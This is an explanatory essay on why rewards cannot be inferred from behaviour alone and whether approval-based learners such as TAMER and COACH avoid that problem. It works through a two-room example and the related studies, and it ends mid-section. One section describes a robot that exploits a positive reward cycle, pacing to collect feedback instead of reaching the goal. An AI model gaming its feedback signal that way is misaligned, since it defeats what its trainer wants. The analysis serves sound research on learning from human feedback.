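# Whether learning from human approval, as in TAMER and COACH, avoids the unidentifiability of rewards

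## Why rewards cannot be read off behaviour, and the argument that learning approval avoids the problem

In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Somebody has to supply the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write it as a formula. One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer what a person wants from how they do the task. Another is to have a person watch the agent and signal "good" or "bad" as it acts. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a method of this kind called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) followed in 2017.

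An observer cannot identify a person's reward from behaviour alone, because what people do depends both on what they want and on how well they choose. Different combinations of the two fit the same behaviour equally well, however much of it the observer collects. To settle on one of them, the observer needs a rationality model, which is an assumption about how a person's wants and beliefs produce their choices. TAMER and COACH seem not to need one, since the person tells the agent directly which actions are good, but they may instead need an assumption about how people give feedback.

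### Rewards, policies and values

In a simple example, Ana lives in a flat with one cold room and one warm room. At each moment, she can stay where she is or cross to the other room. The rooms are the states, and staying and crossing are the actions. Ana likes warmth and dislikes getting up, so each moment she stays in the warm room is worth 1 to her, each moment she stays in the cold room is worth 0, and each crossing in either direction is worth −1. These values form her reward function, R(s,a), where s is the state and a is the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Ana's policy is to cross when she is in the cold room and stay when she is in the warm one.

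The reward for a single step is a poor guide to what she should do, because crossing lowers her reward now and raises it later. The usual remedy is to add up rewards over the whole future, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each later reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value and a reward two steps away for 0.81. Staying in the warm room forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

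*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the standard definitions. The value V(s) of a state is the average discounted total reward that a policy earns from that state onwards. Q(s,a) is the same total for taking action a first and then following the policy, so Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γV(s′), where s′ is the state the action leads to. For Ana, crossing out of the cold room has a Q of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Sitting there one moment longer and then crossing has a Q of 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

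The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average in that state. Lingering in the cold has an advantage of 7.2 − 8 = −0.8. Crossing has an advantage of zero, because Ana crosses anyway. Advantage depends on the policy as well as the reward. For somebody with the same tastes who never leaves her chair, the cold room has a value of 0, and a single crossing has an advantage of 8.

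### Working backwards with a known planner

Suppose an observer sees Ana's policy and wants to infer her reward. As Skalse and Abate explain, every method for this task contains a rationality model. The simplest is that Ana always takes the best action. A common alternative that allows for mistakes is Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where Q* is the Q of the best possible policy and β sets how reliably she chooses. With β = 1, at each step Ana would leave the cold room 69 per cent of the time and stay in the warm room 98 per cent of the time, because she errs more often where an error loses her less reward.

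Even if the model is exactly right, Ana's policy does not determine her reward function. The policy consists of two free numbers, the probability of crossing in each room, while the reward function consists of four. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the family of rewards that this leaves open. For any function h that assigns a number to each state, we can add γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward of every step without changing the choice between policies. Whatever h adds at one step it takes away at the next, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount.

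If we set h to Ana's own values, 8 for the cold room and 10 for the warm one, her reward becomes her advantages: 0 for the actions she takes, −0.8 for staying in the cold room, and −3.8 for leaving the warm one. A second Ana, who cares nothing for warmth or rest and only dislikes breaking her habits by those amounts, would behave just like the first. Two rewards that lead to the same policy generate data with the same distribution, so no estimator can distinguish them using only the data (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026).

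Changing the flat can distinguish the two rewards. Suppose the door jams, so Ana stays in the cold room when she tries to cross. If she likes warmth, she soon sits down, because sitting has no penalty and each push has a penalty of 1. If she dislikes breaking her habits, she pushes at the door for ever, because pushing has no penalty and sitting has a penalty of 0.8.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this contrast to sort the ambiguities. Representational unidentifiability is the kind that no experiment can remove. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the zero point and the units differ. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good. Experimental unidentifiability is the ambiguity between the two Anas,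 and observing behaviour in more environments removes it. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can choose any environments needs only a few, and that the number grows logarithmically. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that if people choose noisily, as in entropy-regularised models (close relatives of Boltzmann rationality), observations under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. Econometricians often take a shortcut and assume that they know the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still return the wrong rewards.

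All these repairs assume that the rationality model is correct, and the inferred reward can be very sensitive to that model. Skalse and Abate found that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. In the example of Ana's flat, if her true discount factor γ were 0.4, the future warmth would not outweigh the effort of crossing, and she would sit in the cold. An observer who took γ to be 0.9 would infer that a moment of warmth is worth at most a ninth of the effort of getting up, when in fact the two are equal.

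### When the planner is unknown too

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without assuming anything about how well the person chooses. They defined a planner as a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. They assumed that the observer knows the environment and the person's policy π perfectly, and must split π into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

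Their opening theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Some strange pairs of planner and reward are also compatible with Ana's behaviour. She may go to the warm room because she likes it there and chooses well. She may instead hate warmth, love getting up, and reliably choose the worst action open to her. In symbols, let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p does with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), the same policy. Ana may also want nothing, and cross to the warm room and stay there out of habit. Her reward is then zero everywhere, and her planner ignores it. Or her reward may be 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else,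 with a planner that maximises only the immediate reward.

This time, jamming the door does not help us tell the two cases apart. If Ana likes warmth and chooses well, she sits down. If she hates warmth and chooses badly, she also sits down, because she would enjoy pushing at the door and she picks the worst option. Reversing both her reward and the way she chooses leaves her behaviour the same in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore count irrationality as a further source of unidentifiability, beyond the representational and experimental ones.

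Suppose a robot has to act on Ana's behalf and knows only how she behaves. The harm from the ambiguity can be measured by the robot's regret, which is the value of the best policy for her true reward minus the value of the robot's own policy. Armstrong and Mindermann used a result that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for agents with an untrustworthy reward signal. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

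The proof pairs each reward R with its negative, −R, under which every policy's value is the negative of its value under R. A policy's regret under R and its regret under −R therefore always add up to the gap between the best and worst values possible under R, so at least one of the two regrets must be half of that gap or more. The proof then picks the R with the widest gap. In the flat, starting from the cold room, the best value is 8 and the worst is −10, from crossing back and forth for ever, so the gap is 18. A robot that goes to the warm room and stays has a regret of 0 if Ana likes warmth and 18 if her reward is the negative of that. Hedging can even out the two regrets but cannot bring both below 9. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a simpler example, in which the reward might be for being in either of two states. Nothing beats alternating between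 them, and that loses half of the attainable value whichever state is rewarded.

These are worst cases, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations does not rule them out. That includes the Ana who hates warmth and always blunders into it, which most people would call a silly hypothesis. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair gives Ana's behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The indifferent planner with a reward of zero is within a few lines of code of that minimum, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour and an instruction to ignore the reward. The mirror image of the true pair adds only two minus signs to the true pair's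 description.

The result holds only for programming languages that express a few basic operations briefly, because program length depends on the language, and in a contrived one the right pair could have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Such a pair would have to record the exact size of each bias, such as how far irrelevant digits from a social security number shift the price a person will pay for chocolate, and people disagree about what counts as rational. The claim is plausible, but the tie between R and −R is a serious problem even without it.

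Inferring rewards can still work in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a version that Google Maps fitted to 110 million trips, which improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Such methods assume that travellers choose roughly well, which is reasonable on the road. People also constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is because people share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not get from observation alone.

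### The argument from approval

An observer can learn a person's behaviour without any model of the person's rationality. Rawat and Rust note that an observer with enough pairs of states and actions can copy the person's policy, whether or not the actions are good. The copy will include the person's mistakes, however. Armstrong and Mindermann list the usual reasons for wanting the reward instead: the agent may have to outperform the person, work in a new environment, or have goals that people can inspect.

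Evaluative feedback appears to offer something in between. Suppose Ana is the trainer, the human who gives feedback, and the learner is a small robot that moves between the same two rooms. She wants it in the warm room with her, and each crossing drains its battery, so the four numbers from before can serve as her reward for what it does. She watches it and presses a button for "good" or "bad". Her approval function, H(s,a), is the feedback she would give for each action a in each state s. The argument that the robot needs no rationality model is as follows.

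1. The learner only predicts approval. It does not infer the wants behind anyone's choices, so it has no planner to invert.
2. Approval is a stable function of state and action, so enough examples determine it.
3. By choosing the most approved action in each state, the learner gives the trainer what they want.

If all three hold, the learner arrives at the behaviour Ana wants, and nobody has had to assume anything about how well she chooses.

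The premise about prediction is the most secure. Knox and Stone treat learning H as a supervised problem, in which TAMER learns from labelled examples to predict the trainer's signal for a given state and action. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises when an observer tries to split an observed policy into two hidden components. TAMER doesn't split what it observes, so it is as safe from this problem as copying a policy is.

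Stability is more doubtful. Knox and Stone conjectured, without testing this, that H changes over time because trainers probably raise their standards as the learner improves, so they asked for learning algorithms that can follow a changing function. If the trainer says "good" when the robot crosses on Monday but shrugs at the same crossing on Thursday, there is no single number H(cold, cross) for the robot to learn.

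The argument depends mostly on its last premise. An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up future rewards, whereas a TAMER agent looks only for the highest immediate approval. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before pressing the button, so the signal already reflects the trainer's judgement of the action as a whole, and "H already defines a policy". In the flat, Ana must therefore do the planning that the robot does not, and approve of a crossing even though its immediate reward is −1.

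Suppose she instead presses the buttons according to how each moment strikes her, mildly bad for a crossing and neutral for sitting in the cold. A robot that picks the most approved action will then stay in the cold room forever. It predicts her approval perfectly but fails to give her what she wants. So the last premise contains a feedback model, an assumption about how a trainer's wants, beliefs and habits produce their feedback. This model plays the role that the rationality model played for behaviour, and the construction with planners and minus signs can in principle be applied to it too.

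### Approval, policy and reward

Much of the disagreement over whether approval learning escapes the problem comes from running together three things that a learner might acquire. The literature encourages this. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes TAMER's H as the trainer's internal reward function, with the values −1, 0 and +1, while Knox and Stone say that H is not an exact replacement for a reward function. For a foresighted Ana, the quantities come apart like this:

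| State and action | Reward R | Best long-run value Q* | Advantage A* | Approval H | Target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold room, cross | −1 | 8 | 0 | +1 | always |
| Cold room, stay | 0 | 7.2 | −0.8 | −1 | never |
| Warm room, stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | +1 | always |
| Warm room, cross | −1 | 6.2 | −3.8 | −1 | never |

The approval function describes Ana's button presses. The target policy is the behaviour she wants the robot to learn. The reward function defines what makes that behaviour worth wanting, and it is the only one of the three that a learner could use to work out what to do when the flat changes.

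If the premise about the trainer's foresight is true, a learner can get from approval to the target policy by taking the most approved action in each state. It need not learn the exact numbers, since Knox and Stone require only that the learned function rank the actions in each state in the same order as H. The approval values cannot be recovered from the policy, because a trainer who gives +5 and +2 where Ana gives +1 and −1 ends up with the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that inferring the reward from the target policy is also impossible without a rationality model.

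A robot with a perfect copy of H may therefore behave exactly as Ana wishes without containing any information about whether she values warmth, company or a full battery. If the door jams and the robot's description of its state records only which room it is in, its learned H still gives +1 for crossing, and the robot pushes at the door until Ana presses "bad" often enough to change the prediction. A robot that had her reward function and knew the door was jammed would stop at once.

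## TAMER: predicting the trainer's approval of each action

The argument from approval assumes that the learner only predicts feedback. This is almost true of TAMER, whose core is an ordinary regression with no part that represents what the trainer wants. But TAMER does model the trainer in what look like engineering details, such as its assumptions about how long people take to press a button and what it means when they press nothing.

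### The algorithm

The basic version in Knox and Stone's 2009 paper describes each pair of state and action by a list of numbers, called features. A model turns the features into a predicted feedback value. After setting the model's starting values, the algorithm repeats these steps for as long as the task runs:

1. Read h, the feedback that the trainer has given since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, calculate the error, which is h minus the prediction for the previous action, and adjust the model to shrink it.
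3. Observe the current state and predict the feedback for every available action.
4. Choose the action with the highest prediction and store its features.
5. Take the action and wait for the next step.

The experiments used a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Each update changes a weight by α × error × feature, where α is a small step size.

Ana's robot needs only four features, one for each pair of room and action. Each feature is 1 for its own pair and 0 otherwise, so each weight is the predicted approval of one pair. All weights start at 0, and α = 0.2. In the cold room, the robot's two predictions are tied, and it happens to stay. Ana presses "bad", so h = −1, the error is −1, and the prediction for staying falls to −0.2. Crossing, still at 0, now has the higher prediction, so the robot crosses. Ana presses "good", and the prediction for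 crossing rises to 0.2. The next "good" for a crossing has an error of only 0.8 and raises the prediction to 0.36. The predictions are still far from Ana's true +1 and −1, but the robot has chosen correctly since her first press.

Reinforcement learners usually take some random actions to find out whether anything better exists. Knox and Stone found that TAMER did not need random actions in the tasks they studied. If the trainer keeps punishing a bad action, its predicted approval falls below another action's, and the learner tries that one instead. But the learner may never try an action that the trainer does not know about or cannot evaluate.

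The learner skips the update when h is zero because the trainer may have looked away or stopped training because the behaviour is good enough. Without this rule, every silent step would pull a prediction towards zero, and a well-trained robot would gradually lose its training after Ana left the flat. Knox and Stone's first paper on the method, *TAMER* (2008), treated a silent step as an unlabelled example. This assumes that silence is not feedback, though some trainers may use it to mean something.

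Most tasks have too many states for anyone to comment on each. Tetris, the game of stacking falling blocks, has more than 2²⁰⁰ possible boards. Knox and Stone described a board by 22 numbers, such as the heights of the columns and the number of holes, and each placement of a block by how it would change those numbers. If the trainer presses "bad" when a block covers a hole, the predicted approval falls for every placement that would do the same. A few hundred signals can then be enough to predict approval throughout the game, provided the trainer's approval depends on the features the designer chose.

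### Crediting delayed feedback

The Tetris learner placed less than one block per second, so trainers could respond to each placement. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must get out of a valley, the learner acted about every 150 milliseconds. By the time a trainer reacted to one action, the learner had taken several more.

TAMER handles this by assuming that each signal refers to one recent action and that the delay follows a known probability density f. The credit of an action is the probability that the trainer meant the signal for it. If the action began tᵢ seconds before the signal and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, the credit is the area under f between those two times:

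cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ.

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely and that no other delay occurred. The density is therefore 1/0.4 = 2.5 per second within that range. If a trainer presses "good" just as a time step ends, the credits are as follows:

| When the action took place | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 s range | Credit |
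|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s before the signal | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s before | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s before | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s before | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The learner blends the features of these actions in proportion to their credit and compares h with its prediction for the blend. Suppose each action has its own weight, and the current predictions for the three credited actions, most recent first, are 0.2, 0 and 0.4. The blended prediction is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the three predictions rise by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03.

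If the trainer meant only one action, the other two have received praise by accident. Knox and Stone expected such errors to do little harm because the credit is spread out and, over many signals, an action that merely happened to be nearby should receive both praise and blame. But the errors don't average out when two actions always occur together. If each always gets half the credit, feedback of +1 fits an approval of 1 for both as well as it fits an approval of 2 for one and 0 for the other. More training with the same pattern cannot show which is right, so TAMER has a small unidentifiability problem of its own, though varying the learner's behaviour removes it.

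The density f is a modest feedback model. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) proposed using a gamma distribution for f, a lopsided curve that resembles the distribution of people's reaction times in visual search experiments. They suggested calibrating it by timing each trainer on such a search. This assumption is much easier to check than a rationality model, because no test that simple would reveal the planner behind a person's choices.

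The gamma curve can still assign credit to the wrong actions. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), people trained a learner to play a bowling video game. The learner played better with a uniform density that reached back four seconds than with the gamma curve. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw. The gamma curve gives less than 2 per cent of the credit to actions that old, while the uniform density gives them more than half. Measuring the trainers' reflexes would not have revealed this mismatch, because they were waiting for the result.

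Trainers may also respond to things that have not happened yet. Knox and colleagues give the example of an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake. They cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 15 of 18 people rewarded a simulated kitchen agent for objects it had not yet handled. TAMER credits only past actions, so it would assign such praise to whatever the agent had just done.

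### Why TAMER looks one step ahead

In a game of checkers, an ordinary reinforcement learner may get no reward until the end, and then has to work out which of its moves led to it. A trainer who understands the game can press "bad" right after the losing move, before the learner has lost a piece. TAMER looks only one step ahead because it relies on this foresight, as Knox and Stone stated in their 2008 paper.

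A learner that treated feedback as reward would maximise H(s₀,a₀) + γH(s₁,a₁) + γ²H(s₂,a₂) + …, the discounted sum over the actions to come. TAMER sets γ to 0, which leaves only the first term. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that the learned function is then both a model of the feedback and an action-value function, Q. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly classes TAMER as replacing the task's reward with predicted feedback. It treats the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward as the central contribution of this family of methods.

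In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) interpret H(s,a) as roughly the Q-value of taking action a and then following the policy the trainer has in mind. Ana's feedback would then be 8 for leaving the cold room and 7.2 for lingering there. She would hardly press "good" for lingering, so her feedback can match the order of the Q-values but not the values themselves. Q-values already include future rewards, so if feedback did equal Q, adding it up over time would count those rewards more than once. It could also trap the learner in a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions whose feedback sums to more than zero.

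Looking only one step ahead makes learning much simpler. But Knox and Stone (2014) note that it forces the trainer to "micromanage" the learner, because the learned model represents a policy rather than the task's goals.

The learner also copies the trainer's planning errors. Suppose that on reflection Ana wants the robot to plan with a discount factor of 0.9, but in the moment she judges its actions as if the factor were 0.4. The future warmth then seems too small to justify draining the battery, so she presses "bad" when the robot crosses, and it learns to stay in the cold. An observer who knew about her short-sightedness could correct for it, but TAMER reproduces it because the method has no way to use that knowledge.

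### The ordering condition

TAMER's predictions need only put the actions in each state in the right order. With Ĥ for the learned function, Knox and Stone write this condition as follows, for any two actions a₁ and a₂ in the same state s:

Ĥ(s,a₁) > Ĥ(s,a₂) if and only if H(s,a₁) > H(s,a₂).

They settled for the right order because small updates over a short training session rarely bring the predictions close to the true values.

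This condition is far weaker than knowing a reward function. We can rescale or shift the approval values by a different amount in each state, and the learner's policy stays the same as long as the order of the actions does. Adding 100 to the approval of both actions in the cold room, for example, doesn't change how Ana's robot behaves. Adding 100 to the reward of both actions there would make a reward-maximising robot leave the warm room and stay in the cold one for ever, because staying there would earn 100 per step, a discounted total of 1,000 with γ = 0.9, while staying in the warm room earns at most 1 per step.

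Rewards have to be comparable across states because a planner weighs a loss in one state against a gain in another, which TAMER never does. To choose correctly, Ana's robot only needs to know which action is better in each of two rooms, so there are four possible answers. Her reward function consists of four numbers, each of which could take any value.

When Knox and colleagues had TAMER model approval as a function of the state alone, it showed no appreciable learning. They explain that a trainer would then have to rank all the states correctly, whereas with actions included, it is enough for the best action in each state to rank highest.

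However, the algorithm learns the ordering only indirectly, by reducing the error in its predicted approvals, and smaller errors don't always give a better ordering. Suppose the true approvals of two actions are 0.1 and 0. Predictions of 0 and 0.05 are nearly right but lead to the wrong choice, while predictions of 50 and −50 are far off but lead to the right one. A flexible model with plenty of data can get both the numbers and the order right. If a model is too simple to fit all the feedback, reducing its average error may put actions in the wrong order in some states.

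### Tetris and Mountain Car

In the Tetris study, nine people trained learners using two keys, one for positive feedback and one for negative. Five had a background in AI, and four had none in computer science. Nobody told them how the learner worked. After two practice runs, their learners cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. Among other published methods with stable results, the best was clearing about 5 lines per game at that point and took 120 games to reach 50.

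By 2009, other methods had reached much higher final scores than TAMER. Policy search, which adjusts a policy directly and keeps whatever scores well, learned nothing for at least the first hundred games. But a genetic algorithm cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games, and another search method cleared 348,895 after 5,000. Most of TAMER's trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the learner further.

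Something other than the trainers' skill may have held TAMER back. The search method that reached 348,895 lines also used a linear combination of the same kind of features, so a model as simple as TAMER's could have ranked placements extremely well with the right weights. In their 2008 paper, Knox and Stone suspected that the constant step size was a problem. They also suggested that the model might be able to represent an excellent policy but not fit a trainer's feedback. In that case, weights fitted to the feedback could rank placements poorly even though better weights existed, but the experiment did not separate this effect from the limits of the trainers' own judgement.

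Mountain Car is a better test of foresight. The car starts between two steep hills and has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to reach the top of one. It must first drive away from the goal, and a TAMER agent will learn to do this only if the trainer approves of it. Nineteen people trained the car for three runs of twenty attempts each, with the first run as practice. Knox and Stone compared the results with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well over three attempts and the other over twenty. On average, TAMER beat the three-attempt version throughout. It beat the twenty-attempt version for the first five attempts, and after that the two performed about equally. Agents taught by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the twenty-attempt version.

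So ordinary people can provide the foresight that TAMER needs, at least in a simple task where the right strategy is easy to see. In both studies, though, Knox and Stone told the trainers to aim for the highest score on the task's own measure. The results show that people can convey a given goal through approval, but the studies did not test whether approval captures what trainers want when nobody has given them a goal.

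### Deep TAMER and later real-time methods

A linear model over hand-picked features cannot learn much from raw images, so Deep TAMER replaced it with a neural network. Warnell and colleagues tested this on the bowling game, where each state consisted of the two latest screens, or 51,200 pixel values. Before any human took part, they trained part of the network to compress these screens into 100 numbers. They then used the trainer's feedback to train only a small network that took these numbers as input.

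Deep TAMER also fits the feedback to each recent action separately, weighted by that action's credit, instead of fitting it to a blend of actions, as TAMER does. It stores every signal and learns from it repeatedly, because people respond only about once in 25 time steps.

Nine people each trained a Deep TAMER learner for 15 minutes. The learners' average score passed the trainers' own average after seven minutes, and six of the nine trainers ended up with a learner that played better than they did. The original linear TAMER, trained by nine other people, failed to learn a useful policy in the same time. Approval has an advantage over imitation here, because the trainers only needed to recognise a good throw, which is easier than making one. They also needed little foresight, because the pins fell within seconds and they could wait for the result before responding.

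Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) dropped the one-step view in *GUIDE*. Their trainers rated the learner continuously by moving a mouse over a scale, and the method assumed that each rating lagged the learner's behavior by a fixed one or two seconds. It treated the ratings as reward, added them to the task's own reward, and planned ahead with γ = 0.99. In two maze games, learners trained by 50 people succeeded up to 40 percentage points more often than those trained with an updated version of Deep TAMER.

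The comparison does not show that looking one step ahead was the problem, because GUIDE's learners also received the task's reward and denser feedback, while the Deep TAMER version had only the human signal. Adding the task's reward also reintroduces the signal TAMER was meant to replace.

### What TAMER assumes about the trainer

TAMER never infers why the trainer pressed a button, but the policy it learns is the one the trainer wants only if four things are true of the trainer:

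- Foresight: the trainer judges an action by where it will lead, or sees the result before the time for giving credit runs out.
- Competence: the trainer can tell better actions from worse ones and knows which actions are available.
- Attention: the trainer responds to what the learner has just done, within the expected delay.
- Stable ordering: the trainer keeps ranking the actions in each state in the same way.

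Foresight and competence cover much of what a rationality model describes, since both concern how well a person's judgements follow from what they want. But here they apply to judging someone else's actions, which people often do better than acting themselves. Both traits still vary between people. In the GUIDE study, the 15 trainers who scored highest on tests of skills such as mental rotation produced better learners than the group as a whole.

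The rule that ignores silence partly addresses the problem of an inattentive trainer. It protects the learner when the trainer stops giving feedback, but careless feedback can still mislead it.

Knox and Stone themselves doubted the assumption of stable ordering, and conjectured in 2009 that the approval function is a "moving target". Knox and colleagues illustrate the conjecture with a dog learning to touch a circle on a wall. The owner first rewards it for walking towards the wall, then only for touching the wall, and then only for touching it higher up. Knox and colleagues also observed that trainers seldom have a single policy in mind. Trainers accept a range of "good enough" behaviour, which can widen when they get bored and narrow when the learner improves.

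They addressed this by having the robot learn in small steps, so that recent feedback counts for more than old feedback. Suppose the robot's prediction for crossing has reached +1 and Ana starts pressing "bad" for it. With a step size of 0.2, the prediction falls to 0.6, 0.28, 0.02 and then −0.18, turning negative at the fourth press. If the robot instead averaged all its feedback, and Ana had already pressed "good" twenty times, the prediction would not turn negative until her 21st press of "bad".

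This works well if Ana has changed her mind about crossing. It works less well if she has only become stricter, because an update changes the predictions for what the robot has just done and leaves unrelated predictions at the old standard. Suppose Ana can give graded feedback, and early in training she gave +0.6 when the robot got as far as the doorway. Later she expects more and gives only +0.3 for a full crossing. The prediction for crossing falls below 0.6, and the robot stops in the doorway again, which Ana never preferred. She can correct this if she is still watching.

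Deep TAMER relies more than the original on the trainer's standard staying stable, because it keeps all the feedback from a session and goes on sampling from it. Signals given under an old standard therefore continue to shape its predictions. Ji and Chen (2025) noticed that very similar behaviour received different scores at different times. In *Pref-GUIDE*, they reused the GUIDE recordings but instead compared scores only within windows of about five seconds. If a score is the trainer's real opinion plus a slowly drifting standard, subtracting one score from another given a few seconds later nearly cancels the standard.

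With feedback from the 15 trainers who did best on the cognitive tests, learners trained on the comparisons did better than those trained on the raw scores in all three games. With feedback from all 50 trainers, they did slightly worse in one of the maze games. Comparing nearby scores can remove a slow drift in the trainer's standards, but it cannot correct careless feedback.

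## Whether people give feedback as a reward or as a comment on the action

TAMER treats each feedback signal as a judgement of something the learner has just done. An ordinary reinforcement learner treats the same signal as reward and learns to collect more of it. The two can behave very differently given identical feedback, so the designer has to decide what trainers mean by "good" and "bad".

### Two ways to learn from the same signals

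*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two kinds of learner. One, a reward-maximising learner, picks the actions that bring it the highest discounted total of feedback.

An action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about the target policy, π*. It gives every policy the trainer might want a starting probability, P(π*), and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

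P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each factor after the first is the probability that a trainer who wanted π* would give feedback f for action a in state s, so these factors are an explicit feedback model. In the simple model Ho and colleagues used, feedback f has a likelihood of 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) if the action is right under π* and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) if it is wrong. The ratio of the first to the second is e^(2f). A full "good" (f = 1) therefore multiplies the odds that the action is right by about 7.4, a full "bad" (f = −1) divides them by about 7.4, and silence (f = 0) leaves them unchanged.

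If this learner starts with no preference among policies, it ends up choosing the action with the largest running total of feedback in each state, because multiplying the odds by e^(2f) adds 2f to their logarithm. Like TAMER, it looks only one step ahead, but TAMER predicts how much feedback an action gets each time, whereas this learner adds the feedback up. If Ana has given +0.5 five times for a passable action and +1 twice for the best one, the totals are 2.5 and 2, so the action-signalling learner chooses the passable action. Its feedback model can't represent "fairly good", because it counts any positive signal as evidence that the action is the right one.

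### A positive reward cycle

In Ana's two-room flat, it makes no difference whether the robot treats her feedback as a reward or as a comment on its actions. She presses "good" for as long as the robot stays in the warm room, so a robot trained to maximize presses will go there and stay.

In a variant of this example, a corridor lies between the rooms, and each training run ends when the robot enters the warm room. Ana gives +1 when the robot moves from the cold room to the corridor, +1 when it moves from the corridor to the warm room, and −0.5 when it turns back from the corridor to the cold room. These signals make sense as comments on the robot's actions.

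A reward-maximising robot with γ = 0.9 compares two plans from the cold room. Going straight to the warm room earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Walking back and forth between the cold room and the corridor earns +1, then −0.5, then +1 again, and so on for ever. Each round trip is worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 and takes two steps, so the total is 0.55/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.89. The robot never goes in. It has found a positive reward cycle. In the corridor, the learners weigh up their options like this:

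| Learner | Enter the warm room | Turn back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step (TAMER) | predicted feedback +1 | predicted feedback −0.5 | enter |
| Action-signalling, after one signal for each move | 95% likely to be right | 5% likely to be right | enter |
| Reward-maximising, γ = 0.9 | worth 1 | worth 2.11 | turn back |

Ana could break the cycle by making "bad" for turning back stronger than −0.71, or by giving less than 0.77 for reaching the corridor. The robot would also go in if its discount factor were below about 0.82, even though the feedback around the loop would still add up to more than zero. For this reason, Ho and colleagues use a stricter definition, which counts a loop only if it brings the learner more reward than the target policy does. They prove that a trainer whose feedback contains such a loop and never changes cannot teach the target policy to a reward-maximising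 learner, because the learner settles on whatever brings the most reward.

The same three numbers would also fit a trainer with a different aim. Suppose Ana wanted the robot to pace between the cold room and the corridor, perhaps to sweep both floors, and meant her signals as rewards. They would work very well, since pacing earns the most reward. Her feedback therefore fits both "go to the warm room, and I am commenting on your moves" and "keep pacing, and I am rewarding you", much as different pairs of planner and reward fit the same behaviour. Another year of the same signals would not help the robot tell which she means. To choose between the two, it needs a model of how Ana gives feedback.

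### What people's feedback looks like

Ho and colleagues built a task in which such loops are possible. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, and a house is in the top right corner. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The trainer has to teach the dog to follow the path to the house and stay off the garden.

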